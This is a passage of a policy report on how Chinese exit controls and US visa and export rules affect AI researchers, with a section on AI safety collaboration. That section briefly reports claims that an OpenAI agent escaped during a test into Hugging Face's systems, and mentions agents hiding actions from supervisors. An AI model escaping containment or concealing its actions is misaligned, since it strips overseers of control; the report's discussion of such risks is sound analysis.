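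The dozens of outlets that have repeated these stories all rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so their coverage is not independent confirmation. The core of the May report is still believable because it fits the 2025 travel advice and the treatment of the Manus founders, and because Bloomberg's sources described the same practice again four months later. The extent of the family requirement is much less certain.

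### The published rules

The State Council approved the outbound investment rules, which cover the route Manus had taken, on 17 April 2026, ten days before the Manus order. According to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), a founder who moves Chinese technology to a holding company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands is making an outbound investment, which the government can review for security risks and undo. The rules apply to individuals as well as companies. Fines can reach 1% of the amount invested, which would be $20 million on a deal the size of Manus, so the power to reverse a sale is the greater threat.

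Article 13 of the same rules limits sending technical staff abroad and guiding or training people across borders. It covers both banned technology and technology that needs an export licence, according to a translation by the law firm Han Kun (2026). Freshfields adds that the article applies even without any investment, for instance when a Chinese company licenses its technology to a foreign firm and lends that firm two engineers.

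The exit rules that took effect on 15 September are narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Article 4 does not name any industry, although Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the rules specifically target people in batteries, rare earths and AI. Song and Guan stress that officials must find both a breach of the export rules and a possible danger to security, and cannot stop anyone merely for working in AI or for a particular company.

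China's immigration agency gave foreign critics the same answer, saying in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that tourism, study and business trips will go on as before. An unnamed professor at the police university, interviewed by the newspaper, accuses Western media of a double standard, and the article notes that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad would seriously damage national security. The comparison is fair for Article 4, but it does not answer the objection to the reported approvals, which apply to people who have broken no rule and which the agency did not discuss.

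The regulation also normally requires officials to tell a banned person in writing about the facts, the reasons and the ways to appeal. They can skip this where notice might affect national security (Sinocism has the text), which is the most likely ground for banning an AI researcher. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that advises on the subject, had found no reported case by 6 November, but it is hard to know how often officials use the regulation because bans they don't have to explain may never be reported.

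Employers may restrict travel more than the rules require. Song and Guan advise technology companies to sort staff by sensitivity, keep written records of trips and review any plan to join a foreign competitor. They also suggest considering whether a conversation alone could transfer controlled technology. A company that follows this advice will have its own approval system, although the regulation does not create one.

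In October, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export controls, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published that month, reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and that the ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the proposed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

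The draft matters for researchers because both published regulations depend on export law. A longer list of controlled technologies gives an engineer more ways to break Article 13 by training a foreign colleague, or to lose the right to travel under Article 4. A scientist should be safe presenting a published paper in Vancouver, but might not be if they explain over dinner which unpublished variations failed. A government would most want to keep this kind of tacit knowledge.

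### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials have not publicly explained the approval requirement, so what is known of their reasons comes from the same anonymous sources. The officials reportedly fear that travelling experts will reveal how far Chinese AI has advanced. They worry about technology theft and foreign companies poaching staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. They also fear that the United States might use a detained expert as leverage. The precedent is Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Trump's first term.

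Fear of detention explains the 2025 advice well, because it focused on the United States and its allies. It explains the 2026 approval requirements less well, because they reportedly apply to overseas travel in general. Fear of leaks fits the requirement that researchers describe every meeting when they return. Neither fear fully explains why a spouse would need permission for a short holiday, though a relative could be detained too. A more natural explanation is that officials want to make sure researchers come back, since a researcher whose family has stayed in China is less likely to emigrate.

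Meta's purchase of Manus seems to have made Chinese officials much more afraid of poaching. InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg, links their growing concern to the deal. It also explains that private firms became a target because much of China's AI elite rose to prominence after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, at large technology companies and start-ups, where the older controls on state employees did not apply.

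Economic worries may also play a part. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the combined limits on people and money suggest a government "deeply concerned about economic weakness and substantial capital outflows" (quoted by Prior). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that about $1 trillion left China in 2025. Such worries could help explain the outbound investment rules, but they are a poor explanation for approvals that reportedly single out people in AI and chips.

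### Conferences and collaborators

Researchers who need permission will presumably attend fewer foreign conferences, especially at short notice. The evidence so far is the trip cancelled in 2024 and perhaps Liang's absence from Paris. The Next Web expects the controls to complicate international collaboration but gives no figures. China's measures are much milder than the Soviet exit system.

Researchers are most likely to miss out on new contacts, as Chinese scientists with American partners did after 2018. A senior engineer at Alibaba who misses two conferences can still write to the people she knows, but she will not meet a doctoral student whose unpublished idea would have saved her team a month. If her company also discourages video calls, she may lose some of her old contacts.

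Measuring the effect of exit controls on foreign co-authorship would require comparing restricted researchers with similar Chinese researchers who can travel freely, before and after the travel approvals began, but only the government has the list of restricted people. Someone could compare whole companies instead, but most of their staff are probably unrestricted, so any effect would look smaller than it is.

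### Founders and returning scientists

Bloomberg expects ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, because the approvals apply to people the state already considers important. Anyone who wants to build a global company therefore has an incentive to leave before officials notice them. Michigan's most highly cited inventors reacted similarly to non-compete clauses.

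Manus's founders moved to Singapore a few months after launching their product, but the move did not protect them. Some founders may conclude that they should start abroad, with no Chinese office or staff. According to The Next Web, several start-ups, including Moonshot AI, have instead considered moving their legal home from abroad back to mainland China. In April the government had also told leading AI firms to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. If the start-ups do return, Beijing will gain some control over them but may lose foreign investment.

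Scientists already abroad may decide not to return to China. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns them that they could lose the freedom to leave if they go back, and points to what happened to earlier returnees during the Cultural Revolution.

Exit controls could also discourage researchers abroad from returning to China, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group had joined Chinese institutions within six years. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers implied by the Carnegie Endowment's figures would return over the next six years. If the approvals cover 200 people in China, and a tenth of them would otherwise have emigrated in that time, the controls would prevent 20 departures. China would have no net gain in researchers if the controls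 also deterred 20 of the 150 from returning, or about 13%.

The figure of 200 people and the share who would emigrate are both invented. The people under control are probably more senior than the average returnee, so each departure prevented may matter more. But some returnees also matter a great deal, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. The available data are not enough to answer the question, because the Carnegie count describes 2025 and Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up ended that year, before Bloomberg reported the approvals.

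### Foreign recruits

While China limits its own researchers' travel, it is trying to attract foreign scientists with the visa and grants that The Straits Times describes. Yen gives the example of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist sentenced in the United States for concealing his ties to a Chinese talent programme. Lieber is now rebuilding his work in Shenzhen with resources he lacked at Harvard.

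The technology exit ban in Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, so it does not cover an American physicist who takes a job in Shanghai, though she may still worry. In September 2026 the US State Department advised Americans to use increased caution in mainland China because of exit bans imposed without a fair and transparent process. Foreigners who give false information on a visa application can also be barred from China for one to five years. Such rules are common, but a scientist whose work in China no longer matches what she put on her visa form might worry about this one.

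Foreign citizens born in China are among the recruits China would most like to have, but they face a different difficulty. Under Chinese law, a citizen who settles abroad and takes a foreign nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality, though some keep using their old Chinese documents. Song and Guan warn that officials are now more likely to find such cases because they can check passports, travel records and household registration against one another. A professor in California who kept her Chinese identity card could face penalties while a university in Beijing is trying to recruit her.

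Most of the effect on recruits is still only expected. The 30-to-1 ratio describes 2025, before the reported approvals and the new exit rules, so these controls cannot have caused China's weak record in recruiting American-educated researchers. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do China more damage than its limits on money (quoted by Prior). Her main example is a process engineer who cannot board a plane, or who refuses a foreign posting for fear of an indefinite ban. She does not estimate how many such engineers there are.

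## Can restrictions be confined to the people and fields that matter?

Governments can write narrow restrictions but struggle to keep them narrow in practice. The main American attempt, Proclamation 10043, depends on terms that officials have never publicly defined, and it can exclude people for where they studied, regardless of what they have done. Output also fell among researchers with Chinese names but no links to China, which suggests that a narrow rule can frighten people it does not cover.

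### The argument for guarding a few things closely

Only a small part of what researchers know would give a rival a real advantage, and governments have few people to protect it. Officials can check everyone who works on twenty projects, but if they try to guard every engineering department in the country, they will have only a few minutes for each person. A narrow rule also leaves most foreign students free to come, and scientists are more likely to follow a rule and report breaches if they think it is reasonable. Some people who work on security accept much of this. In Senate testimony, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a research institute focused on national security, called the openness of American universities an enduring strength.

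The American government adopted a version of this position in September 1985, three years after the Corson panel reported. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, unlike company research and product development. The policy keeps these results unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it has to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant.

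A university project is either classified, with only cleared staff, or open to any student the university admits. The Corson panel would also have let the government keep citizens of certain countries off some unclassified projects.

The directive makes a large exception for any restriction that an American statute provides for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, noted that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed this loophole. Export and immigration controls both rest on statutes, so a president can comply with NSDD-189 and still stop a foreign student from entering the country to do the open research it protects.

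The directive has nevertheless lasted. The Defense Department restated the policy in a 2008 memorandum, which the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But Congress can still change what is restricted. According to COGR, an association of research universities, Congress moved all satellites, including research satellites, and their technical data from Commerce Department controls to stricter controls.

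The most valuable unpublished AI methods and model parameters belong to companies, whose research falls outside NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research. A government could therefore protect those methods and parameters and leave university papers alone. The House Select Committee on the CCP would not accept that division, since it argues that Chinese weapons programmes exploit published work too.

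### Proclamation 10043 as a test

*Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) bars some Chinese citizens from entering on F visas, for students, or J visas, for exchange visitors. It applies above undergraduate level to those who receive money from, or have ever studied, worked or done research at, a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Permanent residents, spouses of American citizens and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy are exempt. The proclamation does not cover H-1B work visas, so it could stop a Beihang University graduate from starting a doctorate in computer vision but not from taking a job at an American AI company.

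The proclamation does not define "implements" or "supports", or list the exempt fields. The State Department has named AI as a field the ban covers, but it has not published the exempt fields or the list of Chinese entities, according to the immigration law site Law and Border. The White House presented the ban as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology, but Law and Border notes that an officer can apply it without evidence of theft or bad intentions, based only on past study at a university the ban covers.

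The best estimate of the ban's reach comes from *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper assumed that the ban would mainly affect graduates of 11 civilian universities, all of which were on the Entity List, an American list of organisations subject to strict export controls. Seven of these are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have close ties to the Chinese arms industry. The paper also assumed that the field exemption would spare almost nobody in science and engineering, because Chinese lists of relevant technologies are so broad.

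On those assumptions, the ban would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27% of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering annually. Zwetsloot and colleagues call this a low-confidence estimate. It rests partly on a count of 2,847 graduates of the 11 universities who went on to study in America in 2019. Four of the universities, which account for nearly half of that count, did not report how many graduates went to the United States, so the team applied the average share from the others. The count also leaves out people who worked for a year or two before applying, so the true number could be higher.

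Refusals have been well below that range:

| Period | Visas revoked or refused | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June to 8 September 2020 | More than 1,000 revoked | Proclamation 10043 |
| Fiscal year 2021 | 1,964 refused | Proclamation 10043 |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,764 refused | All entry bans by proclamation |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 1,209 refused | All entry bans by proclamation |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 1,102 refused | All entry bans by proclamation |

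The first figure comes from a State Department spokeswoman quoted by The Express Tribune, and the second from Law and Border. The later figures cover temporary visas and come from annual State Department tables: *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for 2022, *Grounds for Refusal Under the Immigration and Nationality Act* for 2023, and the same series for 2024. These figures combine every proclamation that bars a class of foreigners, so they are probably upper limits for Proclamation 10043.

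The House committee says the numbers are low because the Biden administration failed to enforce the ban, and it found graduates of the Seven Sons studying at the six universities it examined. That overstates the problem, because officers did continue to refuse people. Boston University's notice *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021, updated August 2024) mentions several refusals among its graduate students. The students the committee found may have had an exemption or arrived before the ban. Another possible explanation for the low numbers is that graduates of the listed universities stopped applying to America, in which case the number of refusals understates the ban's effect.

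Some visa refusals came after students had already learned most of what the ban might have kept from them. The PIE News describes a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI in transportation, in the United States since 2018, who visited her family in China and could not get a visa to return. Boston University reports that border officers also questioned students who already had visas, turned some away and revoked their visas. The students thought the officers were relying on old enrolments and projects listed in CVs or on their devices.

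People who are wrongly refused have little chance of a remedy. The proclamation creates no right enforceable in court, and the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court treats Congress's power over immigration as broadest in decisions about whom to admit.

The ban remains in force until a president ends it. Biden never did, and in September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP still treated it as current policy and asked Congress to write it into law. Trump has also tied student visas to trade. In June 2025 he announced a deal in which China would supply magnets and rare earths and the United States would keep its universities open to Chinese students (Los Angeles Times, 2025). That makes it harder to present student visa policy as a purely technical judgement about security.

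### Licences for sharing technology

Deemed-export rules come closer to the middle position because they restrict access to particular technology and let the person stay in the country. A company that employs a Chinese engineer checks whether its technology is on the government's control list for China. If it is, the company needs a licence from the Commerce Department before she can see it, unless she is an American citizen or permanent resident. The licence can carry conditions, such as keeping her off one part of a project, but she can still work on everything else.

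Published information needs no licence, so a foreign researcher can read any public paper or use any open-weight model. University research intended for publication is generally exempt too. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that NSDD-189 was meant to free such research from deemed-export limits, but that restrictions on the results can remove the exemption. This discourages universities from accepting secrecy terms. A professor who agrees to keep a sponsor's results confidential may then need a licence for a Chinese student who could otherwise have joined without one. The exemption also doesn't cover a sponsor's own secrets. If a chipmaker lends a laboratory confidential design files, the student may need a licence to open them, even if everyone plans to publish the results.

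For AI companies, the main limit is what the control list contains. Export controls have long covered advanced chip technology, but much of the know-how for training models has no obvious entry on the list. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of which training runs are worth continuing, is also much harder to describe in a list entry than a chip design. Licensing can hurt researchers' job prospects too, because a start-up may prefer to hire someone for whom it doesn't need a license.

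### How many innocent people a check refuses

Any rule that tries to pick out dangerous individuals tends to flag many more harmless people than dangerous ones, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose that 10,000 students apply for visas and 20 of them would pass on secrets. A check that caught 80% of those 20 and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would be very good for a visa interview, but it would flag 499 harmless students along with 16 dangerous ones.

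Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants would do something wrong. If a check catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,980, and officers refuse everyone it flags, they will refuse 499 innocent people, or about 31 for each real case they catch.

In general, a share *p* of applicants would pass on secrets, and the check catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. Officers then refuse *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*) innocent people for each real case they catch. This number depends heavily on *p*, the base rate. If only two of the 10,000 applicants would pass on secrets, it is more than 300.

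Suppose that 1,000 of the applicants studied at universities with military ties, including 15 of the 20 real cases. The base rate in this group is 1.5%, compared with 0.2% for all applicants. Officers could check only this group, or they could refuse everyone in it, which is closer to what Proclamation 10043 does.

| Policy | Real cases stopped | Real cases missed | Innocent people refused | Innocent people per real case |
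|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 10,000 applicants | 16 | 4 | 499 | 31 |
| Check only the 1,000 with military ties | 12 | 8 | 49 | 4 |
| Refuse all 1,000 with military ties | 15 | 5 | 985 | 66 |

Checking only the higher-risk group is much fairer than checking everyone, although it misses twice as many real cases. Refusing everyone in the group, instead of checking them, stops three more real cases but turns away 936 more innocent people. Identifying a higher-risk group therefore helps only if officers then assess each person in it.

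The United States refuses some people on individual grounds. One such ground covers espionage, sabotage and technology transfer, and its technology part requires an officer to know, or have reason to believe, that the applicant intends to break export law. In 2024 officers refused 136 temporary visas on this ground, across all nationalities, and eight times as many under entry proclamations.

A second, independent check would help more. If officers sent all 515 applicants flagged under the first policy to investigators whose check was equally accurate, they would refuse about 13 real cases and 25 innocent people. The two checks have to use different evidence, since a second officer consulting the same list of universities would repeat the first one's mistakes. Investigation also takes time. Law and Border's lawyer reports security checks that lasted more than a year, and one client who waited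 eight years. A student who has to start in September may lose her place even if the check clears her.

Whether 31 refusals per real case is too many depends on what each person would have done if admitted. If the 499 were doctoral students who would have stayed at the 83% rate that Simon reports, the United States would lose about 410 long-term researchers to stop 16 people. That might be worthwhile if the 16 could take the design of a new weapon, but not if they would pass on laboratory notes that become public within a year. Nobody knows the real base rate, and the government has published no error rate for its checks.

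### Measures inside the laboratory

Institutions can protect secrets without controlling who crosses the border. Four approaches differ in what they protect and whom they are likely to frighten.

| Measure | What it protects | What it misses | When people are likely to fear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Files, model parameters, unpublished results | What colleagues tell one another | When access depends on nationality |
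| Staff vetting | The most sensitive jobs | People whom a foreign state recruits later | When employers vet only some nationalities |
| Disclosure rules | Funders' knowledge of outside jobs and money | Anyone willing to lie | When an honest mistake can lead to prosecution |
| Monitoring | Files that someone copies or sends out | Knowledge in a person's memory | When managers watch some groups more closely |

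A company can limit access by storing a model's parameters on machines that only a few staff can reach and letting other engineers run experiments without seeing the whole training recipe. This slows work, because an engineer who cannot see her colleagues' failed runs may repeat them. Universities would often need more detailed basic records first. The University of Maryland told the House committee that its payroll data showed a student's department but not the laboratory or research project.

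Vetting staff, like vetting visa applicants, flags some innocent people, but the mistakes do less harm. If a company vets the 50 people who can reach its best model and has a 5% false-positive rate, it will flag two or three innocent employees. It can investigate them or move them to another project, whereas a student refused a visa loses the degree.

Someone who copies thousands of files one week before resigning is far more likely to be stealing than someone who merely studied in Harbin, so monitoring behaviour produces a lower proportion of false alarms than screening by background. But monitoring does not stop an engineer who remembers the recipe from describing it to a new employer.

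Most of the academic prosecutions under the China Initiative concerned disclosure, even though disclosure rules look like the mildest measure. The House committee wants citizens of rival countries in sensitive programmes to declare all their past affiliations, funding and joint publications. A forgotten co-author could then become evidence of concealment. Researchers would probably be less afraid if they could correct a form without penalty and prosecutors pursued only people who lied to hide something that mattered.

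The committee cites Purdue University as an example for other universities. Purdue now bans funding from rival countries, including for visiting scholars, and has set clear guidelines on research security and export controls. It also restricts sabbaticals and other travel, so the committee's example of good practice includes mobility restrictions.

### Fear and evasion

Any of these measures could still have a chilling effect. Experience since 2016 suggests that people respond to whether they feel like suspects, and that a rule's exact scope may matter less. A rule that covers everyone with access to a certain model, whatever their passport, gives a Chinese engineer less reason to feel singled out. Published criteria, quick decisions and a real right of appeal would let people establish that a rule does not apply to them. Studies of the China Initiative cannot show how well these safeguards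 would work, because the programme barely offered them.

Clear rules are easier to evade, however. Zwetsloot and colleagues think the government keeps its criteria secret so that Chinese officials cannot work around them. If Washington published a list of 11 universities, a Chinese intelligence service could recruit graduates of other universities. It could also use undergraduates, whom the proclamation exempts, or approach students after they arrive. Some applicants already disguise their ties to the Chinese military, and Law and Border's lawyer has seen security checks catch scientists who did.

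The House committee wants to widen the rules by denying visas to people affiliated with 58 universities that China's defence science agency helps to run, or with companies such as Baidu and Tencent. The 58 include Peking University and Tsinghua University, and Tsinghua alone has trained many leading AI researchers. Each gap in a narrow rule becomes a reason to extend it, until it covers much of the talent that the United States wants to attract. Students also can't know which universities will be added to a list after they enrol. The government put Tianjin University on the Entity List in December 2020, after students who had enrolled four years earlier had graduated.

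Defenders of narrow rules can reply that a rule can be useful without stopping every spy, because recruiting a graduate of an unlisted university takes time, and that graduate may know less about weapons than one from Beihang. Guarding the technology more closely than the people can also help against evasion. A foreign service can replace one student with another, but it still has to get past a company's access limits and monitoring to obtain that company's model. These controls protect files better than tacit knowledge.

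## What do the restrictions mean for AI safety research?

Mobility restrictions probably hinder AI safety research, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Safety research includes making AI systems do what people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities and keeping them under human control. Senior Chinese and Western safety scientists still meet, mostly outside the United States, but it is much less clear whether the engineers who build the most powerful Chinese models can join them.

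### Why a rival's progress can help

In safety research, a rival's loss can hurt both countries, even though a government that wants to stay ahead usually counts that loss as its own gain. Suppose an American company finds a way to detect when an AI agent is hiding its actions from the people supervising it. The United States would be better off if Chinese companies used the method too, because an uncontrolled agent in Shanghai could attack computers in Chicago. Blocking the exchange would make America somewhat less safe and give it no competitive advantage. The relative-loss test would give the wrong answer here because it would count China's loss as a benefit to the United States.

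The American government acted on this reasoning in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

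The case for exempting AI safety from mobility restrictions depends on four conditions:

- An AI failure in one country would harm the other.
- The rival would use what it learned.
- The knowledge would improve the rival's safety much more than its capabilities.
- The knowledge spreads mainly when people meet.

Restrictions on movement do little harm to safety research if the knowledge crosses the border anyway. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, mentions reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which could be used without anyone travelling, reportedly helped bring the agent under control.

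There is some evidence that China would use safety knowledge. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that works on extinction risk, includes this among several such statements by Chinese scientists. Seventeen Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments that a government think tank drew up, though signing a commitment is much easier than delaying a product.

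The best example of foreign travel that may have mattered is Chinese attendance at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the presence of senior Chinese figures at such meetings was part of the process that led to CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI risks since the late 2010s, so they might have set up something similar without going to Britain.

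### Safety methods that also improve capability

Training from human feedback shows why some governments might refuse to make an exception for safety. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This makes the model more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also makes it a much better product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model a hundred times larger without the training. An engineer who learned the method early, on a safety team, could have returned home knowing how to build a better chatbot.

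Safety testing raises the same difficulty. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to draw out its best performance. One way is to tell the model to think step by step, which also improves its results on many ordinary tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers now build this instruction into some of their models.

They compare four areas in which rivals might work together, and consider verification and shared protocols easier than the other two.

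| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or one side builds in a hidden way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments shape the standard to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a joint computing cluster for safety experiments | A rival uses it to improve its models or tampers with it |
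| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal security secrets or ways to improve the model |

These judgements rest on reasoning about the technology, since rivals have little experience of such joint projects. The comparison also leaves out training methods like the one OpenAI used, which may matter most for controlling AI and are among the hardest to separate from capability. A government could therefore share verification research fairly safely and still have good reason to hesitate to share the rest.

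The side-effects argument is weaker against restrictions on movement than against sharing in general, because OpenAI published its results anyway. The engineer's unwritten knowledge would have helped a rival both build a better product and control its models. Whether the exchange makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

Governments would also struggle to write a safety exception into visa rules, which sort people by nationality, university and broad field. A consular officer cannot easily tell a student who wants to detect deception in AI systems from one who wants to make them more persuasive. Governments could more easily make exceptions for particular meetings or projects. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, made a similar proposal at a US Senate event in April 2026. He called for "safe zones" where researchers from both countries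 could develop safety technology and monitor risks together, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Buying time for caution

Restrictions could also help safety by preserving a lead. A company that is six months ahead of its closest rival can spend four months testing a model and still release it first. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the company is under pressure to skip most of the tests. People have a reason to slow the rival down if they think American companies would be more careful than Chinese ones, or that any clear leader would be more careful than two companies in a close race.

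But restrictions can shrink the team that does the testing. Suppose the tests take four months and the company is six months ahead, so it has two months to spare. If a restriction adds a month to the lead but removes a fifth of the testing team, the tests take five months and the company still has only two months to spare. If tests take *T* months and the team loses a fraction *a* of its members, the restriction must add more than *T* × *a* / (1 − *a*) months to the lead to give the company more spare time. With four months of tests, the lead must grow by almost two weeks if the team loses 10%. If the team lost 42%, the share of leading AI researchers in the United States who took their first degree in China, the lead would have to grow by almost three months. The formula overstates the delay if computers do much of the testing.

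The restrictions can help safety only if they also slow the rival more than the leader, and the studies of citations and papers do not show that they did. The leading company must then spend the extra time on safety rather than on building its next model. A lead over China is also not enough if another American company is close behind, because visa rules do not reduce that pressure. And the rival must not cut its own safety tests to catch up.

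An essay in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that neither country can keep a lasting monopoly on AI capabilities, citing DeepSeek's January 2025 release. The argument for buying time could still hold, since it requires only a few extra months when they matter most. But restrictions on students take years to have an effect, so they are a poor way to gain a few months at a chosen moment. Exit controls or limits on hiring experienced engineers could work faster.

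### Keeping dangerous models from thieves

Someone who steals a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used. A government might therefore keep out people whom a rival state could pressure into stealing the parameters. This helps only if border rules would stop the likely thieves, and they would not stop hackers abroad or citizens with money troubles.

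Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks theft could hardly match what Chinese researchers contribute, which he puts at a quarter to a third of American AI research (quoted by KrASIA). This argument is strong for research as a whole but weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one theft could do harm that no number of papers would make up for. The risk of theft is therefore a more convincing reason to restrict the few people who can access the most dangerous models, and a company can vet those people and limit their access whatever their nationality.

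Tighter access would hurt safety researchers, among others, since many of them need to examine the strongest models. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, suggests treating "flight risk" as real when deciding who gets access to elite mentors, computing power and frontier models. He opposes discrimination by nationality, but a laboratory that judged flight risk quickly might use nationality as a shortcut and lose a Chinese safety researcher who had no plans to leave.

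Rivals also share an interest in keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting model parameters without disclosing their own security measures. A visa ban could prevent the engineers who would have to write those standards from meeting.

### Who does safety research, and with whom

According to *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, American institutions contributed to 11,829 English-language safety papers between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese institutions to 6,772. The yearly number grew by 365% in China and by 66% in the United States over that period. Tsinghua University had the second-highest total of any organisation, after Carnegie Mellon.

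The count seems to use a broad definition. Many of these papers may concern self-driving cars and other industrial systems, since Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, contributed to more of them than the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese institutions are also less prominent in safety than in AI research overall, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*.

Both analyses sort papers by where the authors work, so they do not show how many safety researchers work outside their country of birth, and there appears to be no count of that. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 figures, about two thirds of the leading AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree abroad. If safety researchers are similar, entry restrictions could affect most of the field, but safety is a small specialty and its mix of nationalities may be quite different.

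Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote safety papers with Americans, and that it has stayed first since. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so the United States would directly lose only a small part of its safety research if joint work with China stopped. It could lose much more if Chinese researchers already working in America left.

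The best-known evidence that such joint work is valuable concerns AI in general. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues analysed about five million AI papers in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), and found that joint papers had more impact than similar papers from either country alone. This does not prove that collaboration made the papers better, since strong scientists may find it easier to attract partners abroad, and a paper with authors in both countries may have more readers who know them.

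US-China collaboration on AI research had already begun to decline by then. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that it peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). More recent figures look steadier. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* counted 134 NeurIPS papers with authors at institutions in both countries in 2024 and 141 in 2025, though their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the conference grew. China was still the West's main partner in AI research in 2025, according to Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025).

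None of the economists who studied the China Initiative looked at AI safety separately, but they found that scientists with Chinese co-authors lost citations and federal grants, and that some changed topics. An American safety researcher with a partner at Tsinghua probably felt similar pressure, though the size of the effect could be quite different. According to China Focus, private foundations pay for much of the cross-border dialogue on AI risk, and people with private funding have less reason to fear a mistake on a federal grant form. Citation losses also don't show whether AI systems became more dangerous.

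### Visas and the main conferences

NeurIPS does not publish how many people miss the conference because they are refused a visa, and there seem to be no such figures for the other main AI conferences in 2025 or 2026. However, when NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City for 2025, it cited rapidly growing attendance and the difficulty some people had getting visas.

Conference attendance is a poor measure of how many researchers were refused visas. NeurIPS (2025) recorded about 24,500 people in San Diego and 463 in Mexico City, where it had planned for about 500. Some of the 463 may have chosen Mexico City because they lived closer to it, and many people without an American visa probably stayed at home. European researchers also held a separate event in Copenhagen. One organiser, Søren Hauberg, said they wanted to welcome people who felt "intellectually homeless" (quoted in Convene's *How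 3 Different Meetings Outmaneuvered Shifting Political Winds*).

The restrictions also affect researchers who aren't Chinese. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because American visas are hard to get, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. For 2026, NeurIPS chose sites in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which gives people a choice, but researchers without American visas will still miss conversations in Atlanta. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* reports that Chinese scientists have also had trouble entering India.

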